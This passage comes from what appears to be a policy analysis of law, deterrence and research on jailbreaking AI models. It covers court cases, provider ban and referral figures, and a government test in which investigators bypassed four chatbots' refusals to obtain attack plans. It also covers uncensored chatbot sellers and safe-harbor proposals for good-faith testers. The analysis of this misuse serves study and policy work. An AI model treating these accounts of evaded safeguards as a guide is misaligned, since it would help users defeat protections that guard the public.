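For images of adults, Parliament has moved closer to punishing users for the prompt itself. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence in England and Wales to share an intimate deepfake without consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating and requesting such an image, which came into force in February 2026. The person requesting the image can be guilty even if nobody makes it.

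Parliament had in mind people who commission images from others, and courts have not yet tested whether prompting a model counts as a request. If it does, a user could commit the offence by asking once and accepting the refusal. Any later attempt to bypass the refusal would be legally irrelevant because the crime would already be complete.

A juvenile court in Badajoz, Spain, gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation in July 2024 for making and sharing fake nude images of girls at their schools. The offences were creating child pornography and violating the girls' moral integrity. The boys had used an app designed to produce such images. An EU directive on violence against women, adopted in 2024, requires member states to criminalize publishing sexual deepfakes without consent by June 2027.

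In June 2026 a Nagoya court sentenced a former primary school teacher, Shota Suito, to three and a half years for offences that included possessing AI-made naked images of girls. Jiji Press' *Japan Court Recognizes AI-Created Naked Girl Images as Child Porn* calls it the first case in Japan to apply the child pornography law to the possession of sexual deepfakes. An AI editing website made the images from photographs of pupils, and the report does not mention anyone bypassing safeguards.

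The National Police Agency counted 114 cases in 2025 in which someone had made sexual images of real children with AI or other editing tools. It confirmed the use of generative AI in only 24 of them. In 65 cases, the suspect attended the same school as the victim. Police responded with warnings or with charges such as defamation and distributing obscene material.

No publicly known prosecution over sexual images in the United States, Britain or the EU has depended on proof that the defendant bypassed an image filter. Prosecutors don't need that proof, and offenders often don't have to bypass a filter. Some image models run on the user's own computer, and some websites exist to make fake nudes. In January 2026 regulators in several countries were investigating Grok because it had been altering photographs to undress people when users asked.

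### What the bypass adds to a case

Most of these cases could have gone ahead on the same charge without any bypass.

| Case | Offence | Part the bypass played | Same charge without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayashi | Creating a virus | Disputed | Yes |
| Kaikatsu Club and Bandai Channel suspects | Obstructing business; also unauthorized access at Kaikatsu Club | None reported | Yes |
| AlienChat developers | Producing and disseminating obscene material | Evidence of intent, and of who produced the material | Doubtful for producing |
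| Zheng and five others | Producing obscene material | Evidence of who produced the material | Doubtful |
| Strahler | Cyberstalking, obscene images of children, publishing forgeries | None needed | Yes |

Outside China, courts have punished what users made with AI or the attacks that followed. Proof that a user had bypassed a refusal would at most have helped to show intent, and prosecutors often had better evidence of that. Hayashi told police why he wanted the malware, and Strahler sent his victims threats.

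The courts in both Chinese cases went further and used the bypass to decide who had produced the obscene material, so the bypass helped establish the crime itself as well as the defendants' state of mind. But neither court treated bypassing the safeguards as an offence in itself. The AlienChat developers could not have been guilty of producing obscene material if the model had produced only harmless conversation under the same system prompt.

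A counterexample would be a conviction for bypassing an AI's refusal to give a harmless answer. The closest known case is also from Shanghai. On November 2, 2026, the court that had tried the AlienChat developers convicted a man named Zong of illegally obtaining computer data, according to a brief machine-written report from DoNews. He had bypassed the protections of a platform that gives customers access to several AI models, and resold its service cheaply through his own website. He made more than 290,000 unauthorized calls to the platform and earned about 34,000 yuan ($4,800). The court gave him a suspended three-year sentence and fined him 40,000 yuan.

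Unlike the other cases, Zong's did not depend on what the models wrote for his customers. But he defeated checks on accounts, internet addresses and digital signatures, not refusals. He registered accounts in bulk and forged signatures, and nothing in the report indicates that he got a model to answer a question it had refused. His case closely resembles that of the seller with the stolen keys. His conviction supports the view that computer misuse law protects account controls much more easily than refusals.

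### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Some kinds of bypass are much more likely to come to light than others, as these cases show. Police discovered Hayashi's malware only because they had arrested him over a SIM card and searched his computer. A user reported AlienChat. The streaming company went to the police after it lost 46,812 accounts, and investigators traced the suspect through communication records. When a hobbyist jailbreaks a model at home and keeps the answer private, there is no victim to report it, and the provider may be the only other party that knows.

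News coverage narrows the sample further. Reporters or officials described Hayashi, the AlienChat developers, Strahler and Suito as the first of their kind, and later convictions like theirs would attract less attention. Japan's juvenile courts sit in private, so the outcomes for the teenagers there may never become widely known. When a defendant pleads guilty, as Strahler did, the court also doesn't have to explain how it would treat disputed evidence.

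Cases that prosecutors drop or never bring are even harder to count. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts warn crimes like Strahler's are becoming harder to prosecute. The known convictions therefore can't show what proportion of people who misuse AI end up in court. They are better evidence of which charges prosecutors think they can prove, and so far those charges have not included jailbreaking alone.

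## Whether the threat of punishment deters

The threat of punishment could be useful even without a conviction for jailbreaking alone, if it made people less willing to try. That depends on how likely they think punishment is and what they could do instead.

Economists often model offenders as people who compare what they stand to gain with what they expect to lose, as Gary Becker did in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version of this model, the expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the severity of the punishment, so doubling the sentence should deter people as much as doubling the chance of catching them.

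Criminologists have found that the threat of punishment usually doesn't deter people. In his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin concluded that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more reliably than a harsher punishment, and that lengthening already long prison sentences adds little deterrence. Few people know what sentence an offence carries, and a punishment that might arrive years later is easy to ignore. People also judge the risk from experience, so someone who has jailbroken a model 50 times without trouble will probably expect none the next time.

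An example with invented numbers shows how this might apply to the hobbyist. Suppose a year of jailbreaking gives him a 1 in 50,000 chance of prosecution, which would cost him $250,000 in legal fees, lost earnings and distress. It also gives him a 1 in 20 chance of losing his account, which would cost him $100 in unused subscription and lost conversations.

| Invented threat | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | Expected penalty |
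|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | 1 in 50,000 | $250,000 | $5 |
| Account ban | 1 in 20 | $100 | $5 |

The threat of an account ban and the threat of court action both carry an expected penalty of $5 for this user. Nagin's findings suggest that the ban would influence him more, because he may know someone who has lost an account and almost certainly knows nobody who has gone to court. But a ban is easier to undo. If he can replace everything he lost for $25, the ban's expected penalty falls to $1.25.

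No provider publishes how many people try to bypass refusals or how many of them it catches, and we would need both figures to put real numbers in the table.

### What providers disclose

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. That is nearly eight times the 1.45 million in the January 2026 edition, which covered July to December 2025, and more than 16 times the 690,000 that *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave for the first half of 2025.

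Bans are therefore common, but it is unclear how many involve jailbreaking. The totals cover every kind of violation, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. One person can also have many accounts banned. The increase could come from more customers, better detection or a wave of fake accounts, so it doesn't show whether bans deter anyone.

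Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals but well under 1% of all bans. Mistakes matter for deterrence as well as fairness, because a penalty encourages people to follow the rules only if those who follow them avoid it.

Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports in those six months to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. About 84% of them concerned files that matched known abuse images. A user can trigger such a report by uploading a file, without getting round any refusal.

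OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company enforces its rules but gives no totals. Automated systems flag an account, trained staff review it in context, and OpenAI may then ban the user and try to stop them from opening new accounts. Most cases end there, but OpenAI tells the police when conversations suggest an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI did not disclose which countries' police received the referrals, how many arrests followed or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of bans.

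Two hundred referrals in the quarter is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Even if ChatGPT had only 200 million, that would be one per million. The referrals also concerned possible violence, so a hobbyist whose role-play threatens nobody has even less reason to expect a visit from the police.

A referral can have serious consequences for the few people it affects. Rijo describes a case in which Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI cited the case as evidence of its referrals' value. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not the chatbot's replies. He was arrested over the alleged threat, and Rijo does not mention a jailbreak.

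OpenAI also publishes reports on groups it has banned. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) mentions romance scammers and users linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. Much of what these groups do, such as writing social media posts, seldom requires a jailbreak.

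Google and Microsoft are not known to publish how many users they ban from their AI services or how many of those bans lead to police referrals. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reports that malicious users pasted publicly available jailbreak prompts into Gemini without success. Microsoft's most detailed disclosure is its suit over Storm-2139, whose members it was preparing to refer to law enforcement.

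A ban can also fail to keep out the person it targets. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's vice president of global policy told the Canadian government that staff had reviewed the account but had not found the credible and imminent planning then required to refer it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). The attacker had also used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would now refer the first account to the police.

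The case shows that at least one banned user got past OpenAI's checks, but not how often others do. It also shows the limits of deterrence, since someone prepared to commit murder is unlikely to worry about losing a chatbot subscription or facing an extra criminal charge for getting round a refusal.

### What a government test of four chatbots found

In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested how much effort it takes to bypass chatbots' safety refusals and reported the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. The tests took place in May and covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

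GAO's investigators asked each chatbot for help planning an attack. They obtained two plans for vehicle bombs and two for attacks on the electricity grid, each in less than 12 hours. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable.

Depending on the chatbot, the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. GAO got past them with what it calls common techniques, though it cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

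The timing of a penalty affects how well it deters. Raw Story reports that one company locked GAO's account only after its chatbot had supplied the information. A ban at that point is little threat to a user who wanted one answer and already has it. It is a bigger threat to someone who wants to keep using the service, and most hobbyists want that more than a person planning an attack does.

The companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have found the same material. That is a fair criticism of claims about how much danger the chatbots added, but it doesn't affect the finding that their safeguards were easy to bypass. The maker of Grok also pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, and that it applies different moderation rules to such accounts. The companies said they had strengthened their safeguards since May.

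GAO's test shows that in May 2026 the difficulty of circumventing safety refusals would not have stopped a determined user, so any restraint had to come from something other than difficulty. The test can't show whether fear of punishment deters users, because GAO's investigators faced no punishment.

### Going elsewhere

Users who fear losing their accounts can stop jailbreaking, but they can also take their requests to a service that doesn't refuse. Criminologists call this displacement. The easier it is to switch, the less a provider's penalty can influence them.

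Some sellers advertise to these customers. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription chatbot whose seller presents it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The security company Sophos found the advertisement in August 2026. The forum post offered plans from $35 to $75 a month, while the service's website charged from $22 to about $47. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, the chatbot supplied source code. The researchers did not run the code, so they could not confirm that it worked.

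The seller of Luciferus claimed to have built his own model. Sophos thought, with low confidence, that Luciferus ran on Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets people download. If so, no AI provider can shut it down by closing an account. Kriminal.ai, which researchers found reselling jailbroken access to Grok, is more vulnerable because Grok's maker can close the accounts it depends on and fix the weaknesses it exploits.

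A user with enough technical skill can remove the refusals from a downloaded model himself, so he doesn't need a seller and no ban can stop him.

Sophisticated users already combine services. According to giga.law's *Report Says Chinese, Russian Hackers Using ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025), OpenAI found that users linked to China and Russia had used ChatGPT together with other models for phishing and covert influence campaigns. If OpenAI bans such a group, the group loses one of several tools.

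Users who switch may end up with a less capable alternative, and customers of an illegal service have to trust its seller with their money and secrets. Sophos could not verify Luciferus's privacy promises. Some casual users will give up instead of paying a stranger on a hacking forum, so displacement weakens deterrence but does not eliminate it.

But a threat that drives dangerous users away can also make them harder to find. OpenAI could refer people to the police only because they had typed their plans into ChatGPT. If they had used a model on their own machines, no company would have seen the conversations.

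### What worked against other cybercrime

Better evidence on deterrence comes from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. The attacks leave traces that researchers can count, and governments have tried several ways of reducing them.

Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang studied the effect of international law in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (2017). Countries began enforcing the Budapest Convention at different times, so the researchers could compare attacks on targets in each country before and after enforcement, with the other countries as a benchmark. Their data covered 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008.

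"Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation", a 2017 study of distributed denial-of-service attacks, found that enforcing the Convention on Cybercrime reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. It found no similar reduction in countries that enforced the convention but opted out of parts of its international cooperation, which suggests that attackers cared about whether police could pursue them across borders. It also found signs that some attackers had moved on to targets in other countries.

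The result gives some support to the view that cybercrime law deters, but it doesn't transfer easily to jailbreaking. Enforcing the convention brought several legal changes at once, and countries that enforced it may also have improved their security in other ways. A denial-of-service attack also has a victim who notices it immediately and may call the police. A jailbreaker only needs to find another model, while an attacker who moves to another country has to find a new target.

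Ben Collier, Daniel Thomas, Richard Clayton and Alice Hutchings compared different kinds of police action in *Booting the Booters* (2019). Booters are websites that carry out denial-of-service attacks for customers, who typically pay a few tens of dollars a month. Many of these customers are young and have little technical skill, so they resemble casual jailbreakers more than most cybercriminals do. The researchers used five years of attack records to test whether the number of attacks changed after each police action.

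Well-publicized court cases had no consistent effect on attacks, and closing a single booter reduced them only briefly. Broader action had a longer effect. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after the site HackForums closed its marketplace for booters. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with the seizure of several sites cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

One of the cheapest measures against booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, may have been among the most effective. From late 2017 to mid-2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that told people searching for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to rise. The advertisements did not increase sentences, but they reached people just before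 they might commit an offence and told them it was illegal, which many may not have known.

These were natural experiments, not randomized ones, so something else could have changed in Britain in the same months, though the comparison with the United States makes that less likely. Researchers could count attacks but not the people who decided against making one.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a later study by Anh Vu and colleagues, examines two waves of booter site seizures that began in December 2022 and shows how quickly such a market can recover. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, for at most about six weeks. More than half the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but lost most of their visitors. The second wave had little effect on the number of attacks.

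Sellers of unrestricted AI could recover in a similar way, since they too can rent a new server and register a new address. They may recover even faster if they run a downloaded model, because they can easily keep a copy.

### Trials of warnings

Randomized trials give firmer evidence about warnings. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014) reports two experiments in which David Maimon and colleagues set up computers for hackers to break into. Only some of the computers displayed a warning to anyone who got in. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502.

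The warning shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave immediately or break in less often. In a related 2015 trial, Theodore Wilson, Maimon and colleagues displayed a message about surveillance instead. Among intruders who stayed longer on their first visit, those who had seen the message were less likely to type commands.

The intruders in these trials had already committed an offence by the time they saw a warning, and some of them may have been automated programs that could not read it. A chatbot can warn users much earlier, when it first refuses a request and they are deciding whether to try again.

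For *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access “Barely Legal” Pornography* (2022), Jeremy Prichard and colleagues built a decoy website and randomly showed 419 people who tried to visit it either one of several warnings or no warning. Of those who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one, depending on the message. The most effective messages told people that police could trace them or that the material might be illegal.

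The effect is large for a few lines of text, but the researchers could not see whether people who turned back went to another site. Visitors may also have turned back out of shame about the material, which someone who asks a chatbot to play a villain probably doesn't feel.

No known published experiment has tested whether warnings or bans reduce jailbreaking. A provider could run one fairly easily by showing a warning to a random half of the users whose requests it had refused, then comparing how many in each half tried to get round the refusal. It would have more trouble finding out how many had switched to a competitor or a downloaded model.

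OpenAI is introducing measures that it could test in this way. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*, OpenAI may warn people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material, then temporarily suspend them, and may permanently close their accounts if they persist. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations with users who seem fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause their accounts if this happens repeatedly. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI describes some of its new measures as ways to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

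Research on the certainty of punishment would support small penalties that follow quickly. OpenAI has the data to find out whether they work.

### Which of the three users a penalty could deter

A warning might well be enough to deter the hobbyist, who is curious, gains little from the answer, and would rather keep his account. A short suspension would probably deter him more than a statute he has never heard of, especially if it came within minutes of the jailbreak. But deterring him makes the public very little safer, because he does no harm with the answer. If the penalty annoys him enough to download a model without refusals, his next experiment may even be harder to monitor.

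The researcher is much easier to deter. She works openly and has a career to lose, and her university's lawyers may worry about liability even if she doesn't. She also can't easily switch to another service, because she wouldn't learn whether this model is safe by testing a different one. A small chance of a lawsuit could therefore deter her more than a large chance of a ban deters the seller.

The seller expects to lose accounts and treats the losses as a business cost. If he makes, say, $5,000 a month from stolen keys, replacing a few of them will not put him out of business. He has more reason to fear prosecution, but a higher chance of being caught would probably deter him more than a longer sentence. The studies of booters suggest that a single well-publicized trial would do little to discourage other sellers. Police would do better to arrest several sellers and seize their sites at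 the same time, though the market might still recover within weeks.

His customers may be easier to influence than he is, because many of them will be less committed to crime and less sure of the law, much like the people who saw the National Crime Agency's advertisements. A similar advertisement beside search results for unrestricted chatbots would be cheap to try. It could truthfully warn that using stolen access or making malware to attack people is a crime, but it could not yet cite a conviction for jailbreaking alone.

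## Whether legal risk discourages good-faith testing

The researcher who sends 500 prompts is easier to deter than the seller, and the public loses more if she stops. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful, useful activity because they fear legal trouble. Most of the evidence on this effect comes from people who look for flaws in ordinary software, so it applies only indirectly to people who test AI models.

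### Letters and testimony

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues published an open letter about independent testing of AI alongside their paper on safe harbors. The letter focused on proprietary models with millions of users, and more than 350 people signed it. Signing a letter takes little effort, and many of the signatories would benefit from easier access to the models. The signatures show that concern about legal risk is widespread among people who follow the subject, but not how many of them have dropped a project because of it.

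Researchers made the same complaint to the US Copyright Office that year, when they sought an exemption from section 1201. Part of this testimony repeats the letter, because the Hacking Policy Council cited the letter's signatures as evidence. The witnesses also had a reason to emphasize the rule's harms, since they wanted it changed.

### Provider policies and closed accounts

Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules. The team found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies had promised to protect good-faith security research, but mostly research into conventional flaws such as unauthorized account access. Meta and Anthropic kept "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Companies with special access programs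 for researchers often rejected applicants without telling them.

More companies now offer appeals, and OpenAI widened its promise to cover academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper. However, OpenAI's current policies also forbid "unsolicited safety testing".

According to Longpre and colleagues, many researchers waited to see what others had done before starting, then used similar methods. Researchers also had an incentive to choose milder attacks, or to test a model's text when its images might have been more disturbing. Some might share their results only with close contacts. If this is accurate, legal risk affects what people study as well as whether they study it, and a count of published papers would not show the change in what they study.

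The paper also reports account suspensions at four companies, which are firmer evidence than these impressions. But it omits most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge how carefully each person had acted. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Most of the testing its authors knew of involved ChatGPT or Meta's Llama 2. Fear of losing an account can't fully explain why testers chose Llama, because downloaded weights also allow deeper tests.

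### Interviews with researchers who had met legal risk

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States or Britain who had experience of legal risk. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to eight lawyers and other professionals who help such researchers.

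*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that some of the researchers had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of research. Others had found security flaws and kept them secret because they feared the consequences, which the study calls stockpiling. The advocacy group disclose.io adds in *Above the Parapets* (2026) that three people had received offers of "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and silence. Legal risk can therefore do harm even when the research goes ahead, because the flaw remains unfixed and a criminal or a foreign government may buy it.

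The researchers named contract law far more often than any other source of risk, followed by the CFAA and the DMCA. A provider would usually struggle to win damages for breach of contract, but researchers told Pisaniello and colleagues that threats disrupted their work even when nobody followed through. One lawyer said that companies often dropped the matter as soon as a lawyer replied. Researchers who could not afford a lawyer may have given in to the same kind of threat.

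These interviews show how legal risk can stop a project, but not how often it does, because Park and Thomas chose people who had already faced the problem. Some of them had continued anyway. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes similar precautions among 20 security researchers whom the Center for Democracy and Technology had interviewed earlier. Some reported flaws through intermediaries, and others never disclosed them publicly.

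### What surveys have measured

Surveys can give a better idea of how common the fear is. In September 2015 NTIA, the US agency that later backed an exemption for AI research, convened companies, researchers and civil liberties groups to discuss how people report software flaws. One of their working groups surveyed security researchers and published the results in NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. A year later, *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reported on a survey of people found through security mailing lists.

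Most British figures come from the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform of the Computer Misuse Act, and the fullest are in its *Bringing the UK’s cyber laws into the 21st century* (2023). The most recent survey is *Under Pressure* (2026), by two journalists, Doe and Whittaker, who recruited respondents through their own websites and social media. Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017) covers ordinary internet users.

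| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 414 security researchers, about half of them in the United States | What makes you hesitate to report a flaw? | 60% chose the threat of legal action |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 security researchers | Have legal concerns led you not to study a product? | More than 38% agreed |
| CyberUp Campaign | 79 British security professionals, 25 of whom did the relevant research | Is the Computer Misuse Act a barrier to your work? | 60% of the 25 said yes |
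| Doe and Whittaker | 90 security researchers and 22 journalists | Has fear of threats affected your work? | 44% said yes |
| Penney | 1,212 US internet users | Would a personal legal threat make you less likely to write about certain topics online? | 75% said yes |

The NTIA result is easy to misread because the question was about reporting a flaw rather than finding one, and respondents could choose several reasons for hesitating. In the same survey, 92% said they generally reported flaws to the vendor or through a coordinator, and 4% typically told nobody. If everyone answered both questions, at least 52% worried about legal action and generally reported flaws anyway. The working group concluded that this fear was "not a barrier per se", although it might change how researchers disclose.

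Gamero-Garrido and colleagues provide better evidence on whether people avoid the research altogether. Their invitation mentioned the challenges researchers face but not the law, so it was less likely to attract only people with a legal grievance. They also listed legal concerns alongside four other possible reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of data or the time required. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. But only 110 of the 1,369 people invited gave usable answers.

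About half of the 110 respondents had ever feared legal action. Just over half of that group, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample, had dropped or changed a project as a result. About 22% had received a legal threat, but only two people had ever been defendants in court. The percentages are only approximate because some answers were inconsistent. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action still agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a product.

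CyberUp's figures are much weaker. It found that 71% of threat intelligence researchers worried about breaking the law, but this was 10 of 14 people, including any who worried only "occasionally". It also estimated that Britain had lost 16,850 security workers to countries with more permissive laws. Three of 17 respondents said their organizations had lost at least 50 employees, and CyberUp assumed that the same share of the country's 1,979 security firms had each lost 50. The CyberUp Campaign's press release gives the estimate but not the three answers behind it. An earlier survey, in which 80% of respondents worried about breaking the law, covered 46 people from 11 organizations, according to ITPro's *80% of cyber professionals say the Computer Misuse Act is working against*.

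CyberUp's respondents also said that fear of breaching the Act had led them to halt more than a third of their vulnerability research. CyberUp concludes that the benefits of this research would otherwise have been at least three times as great, but that does not follow. If researchers now finish about two-thirds of their projects, finishing the rest would add about half as much again.

About half of Doe and Whittaker's respondents had received a legal threat, or 69% if threats to their employers are included. Yet 63% of those who received legal threats did not retract or change their work. The 44% figure for respondents who said fear had affected them may overstate the influence of law, because the survey also covered threats from criminals. People who had received threats were also probably more likely to answer a survey about them.

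Penney's respondents had no special stake in security research. Of these respondents, 39% said a vague law against online bullying would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics. 62% said the same of government surveillance, and 75% of a legal threat addressed to them personally. If AI testers react in the same way, one letter from a provider's lawyers would deter them more than the ambiguity of the CFAA does. Some respondents would also become more cautious if someone else in their social network received a legal notice, so a letter to one tester might also make her colleagues more cautious.

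Penney's respondents predicted how they would react to imagined situations, and people don't always behave as they predict. Penney's *Privacy and Legal Automation* (2019) combined survey answers with an analysis of 500 blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received copyright notices. Penney again found chilling effects, along with evidence that legal information can reduce them.

### An experiment on permission

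Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also ran an experiment on how companies respond when researchers ask for permission. Two academics and two independent researchers contacted 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, asking each for permission to test a particular product for security flaws. The team wrote the emails and randomly assigned the companies to the researchers. Since the requests were nearly identical, differences in the answers should reflect who was asking. About half the emails also mentioned the DMCA, so the team could see whether citing the law made companies more cautious.

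Companies granted 13 of 33 requests from the academics but 2 of 20 from the independent researchers. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028). Mentioning the DMCA made no statistically significant difference. These totals exclude 22 companies that may never have seen the request or with which the team broke off contact. Including them gives a similar result, with 13 of 38 requests granted for the academics and 2 of 37 for the independent researchers.

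Permission usually came with conditions. Only two of the 15 companies that agreed imposed none, and four wanted editorial control over the published report.

The design separates the effect of who sent a request from the effect of its wording, but it can't fully separate the effect of a university affiliation from that of other differences between the researchers. At least 17 of the 20 independent requests in the main comparison came from one person in the European Union. The academics also happened to draw more companies with a published policy on security reports (15 of 33, compared with 3 of 20 for the independents). Such companies seemed more willing to agree, which may explain part of the gap.

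A researcher can buy a printer and test it without the maker's approval, so the maker's refusal is not in itself a chilling effect. The team found more direct evidence of fear while recruiting. Three other researchers agreed to take part and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies they dealt with.

The result is relevant to AI because so much depends on permission under providers' terms. If AI providers respond as the electronics makers did, a university researcher has a reasonable chance of getting permission, while a hobbyist has very little chance, however careful he is. Repeating the experiment with AI providers would be fairly inexpensive and would test this.

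### The case for doubting a chilling effect

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed an earlier exemption for security research, arguing that the exemption's supporters had shown very little evidence that researchers were declining to do good-faith testing. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues designed their study partly to answer this argument. A sceptic could make the same argument about AI today. Longpre and colleagues cite about 20 studies of attacks on released models, several by members of their own team. There is no public record of an AI provider suing someone who only jailbroke a model through their own account. Campaigners also produced some of the most alarming survey figures.

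Some caution may even be useful. Researchers in the Park and Thomas study recommended collecting as little data as possible to reduce legal risk, a practice that also protects the people whose data it is.

Legal risk may have prevented some research even though plenty is published, because abandoned projects leave no papers to count. Threats may also do harm even when lawsuits are rare. A researcher who takes down her article after the first letter never reaches court, and in the survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, about 12 people had received a threat for each one who had been a defendant.

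The claim that legal risk discourages research is more convincing when people can describe the work they gave up or concealed, because invisible losses look the same from outside whether they are large or small. One respondent to the same survey wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade". Together with the interviews, such answers make it very likely that legal risk stops some good-faith security research and has affected a substantial minority of the people who do it. The evidence on AI testers suggests the same effect but is too limited to support a percentage.

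### Fear of a lawsuit and fear of a ban

Surveys of security researchers may also miss account closure, the penalty that AI testers are most likely to face. The NTIA working group and Gamero-Garrido's team asked about legal action, which made sense for products that researchers can buy and keep. An AI provider can end a study without legal action by closing the researcher's account, so she might truthfully answer that nobody had ever threatened to sue her. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers depend on the same access for many projects, so losing the account may also interrupt her other work.

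A lawsuit is unlikely but could be ruinous, especially for independent testers who would have to pay their own lawyers. A university may defend its staff, but experiences vary, and one researcher warned Pisaniello and colleagues that institutional lawyers "are there to protect the university". An account ban is more likely than a lawsuit and does the most damage to researchers who study a single hosted model, whether or not they work at a university.

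A provider's promise not to sue would reassure an independent tester but would not reopen anyone's account. If the provider promised only to restore accounts, a university researcher could finish her study but might still face a claim for damages. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask providers for both legal and technical safe harbors, though neither would bind a prosecutor.

Providers could reduce researchers' fear of lawsuits with little effort by telling them how rarely they sue. This might not reduce the fear of bans, which is more realistic. Anthropic's published totals of banned accounts don't show how many belonged to researchers.

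## Rules and proposals that separate testing from misuse

Any rule that protects good-faith testers has to exclude people who only claim to be testing. Prosecutors, companies and legislatures have set rules that differ in who qualifies, what conduct they cover, which liability they remove and who decides whether a tester has met the conditions.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. Both independent testers and professors can qualify. Longpre and colleagues quote the department's definition, which covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". The tester must also work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to promote security or safety.

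If the researcher uses her 500 prompts to test whether a disguised request can get working malware past a filter, she can reasonably call the result a security flaw. That would be harder if she were testing whether a model gives women worse medical advice than men. The definition mentions safety only in the condition on how a tester uses the findings. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the definition to cover any behaviour that a provider's usage policy forbids.

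Another part of the policy may help her more. Under it, prosecutors should not charge a person with exceeding authorized access unless code or configuration, not just a contract, divides the computer into areas and the person entered a forbidden one. This applies whatever the user's motive, so it helps the hobbyist too. But a prosecutor who shared Kilovaty's view of refusals could argue that a filter is code that divides a computer in this way.

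The policy removes only the risk of federal prosecution under one statute. Federal prosecutors decide who meets its conditions, and a defendant generally can't ask a court to enforce it. State prosecutors enforce their own states' computer crime laws and don't have to follow the policy.

### What providers can promise

A provider can protect a tester in ways a prosecutor can't, because the provider sets the contract terms, decides whether to sue and controls the tester's account. Longpre and colleagues drafted two promises for AI companies to make.

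Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue or threaten a good-faith researcher who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive the terms that forbid her testing, give up any claim under section 1201 and treat her work as "authorized" under the CFAA. If someone else sued her, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

In return, she would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service. She would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she came across another person's data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies.

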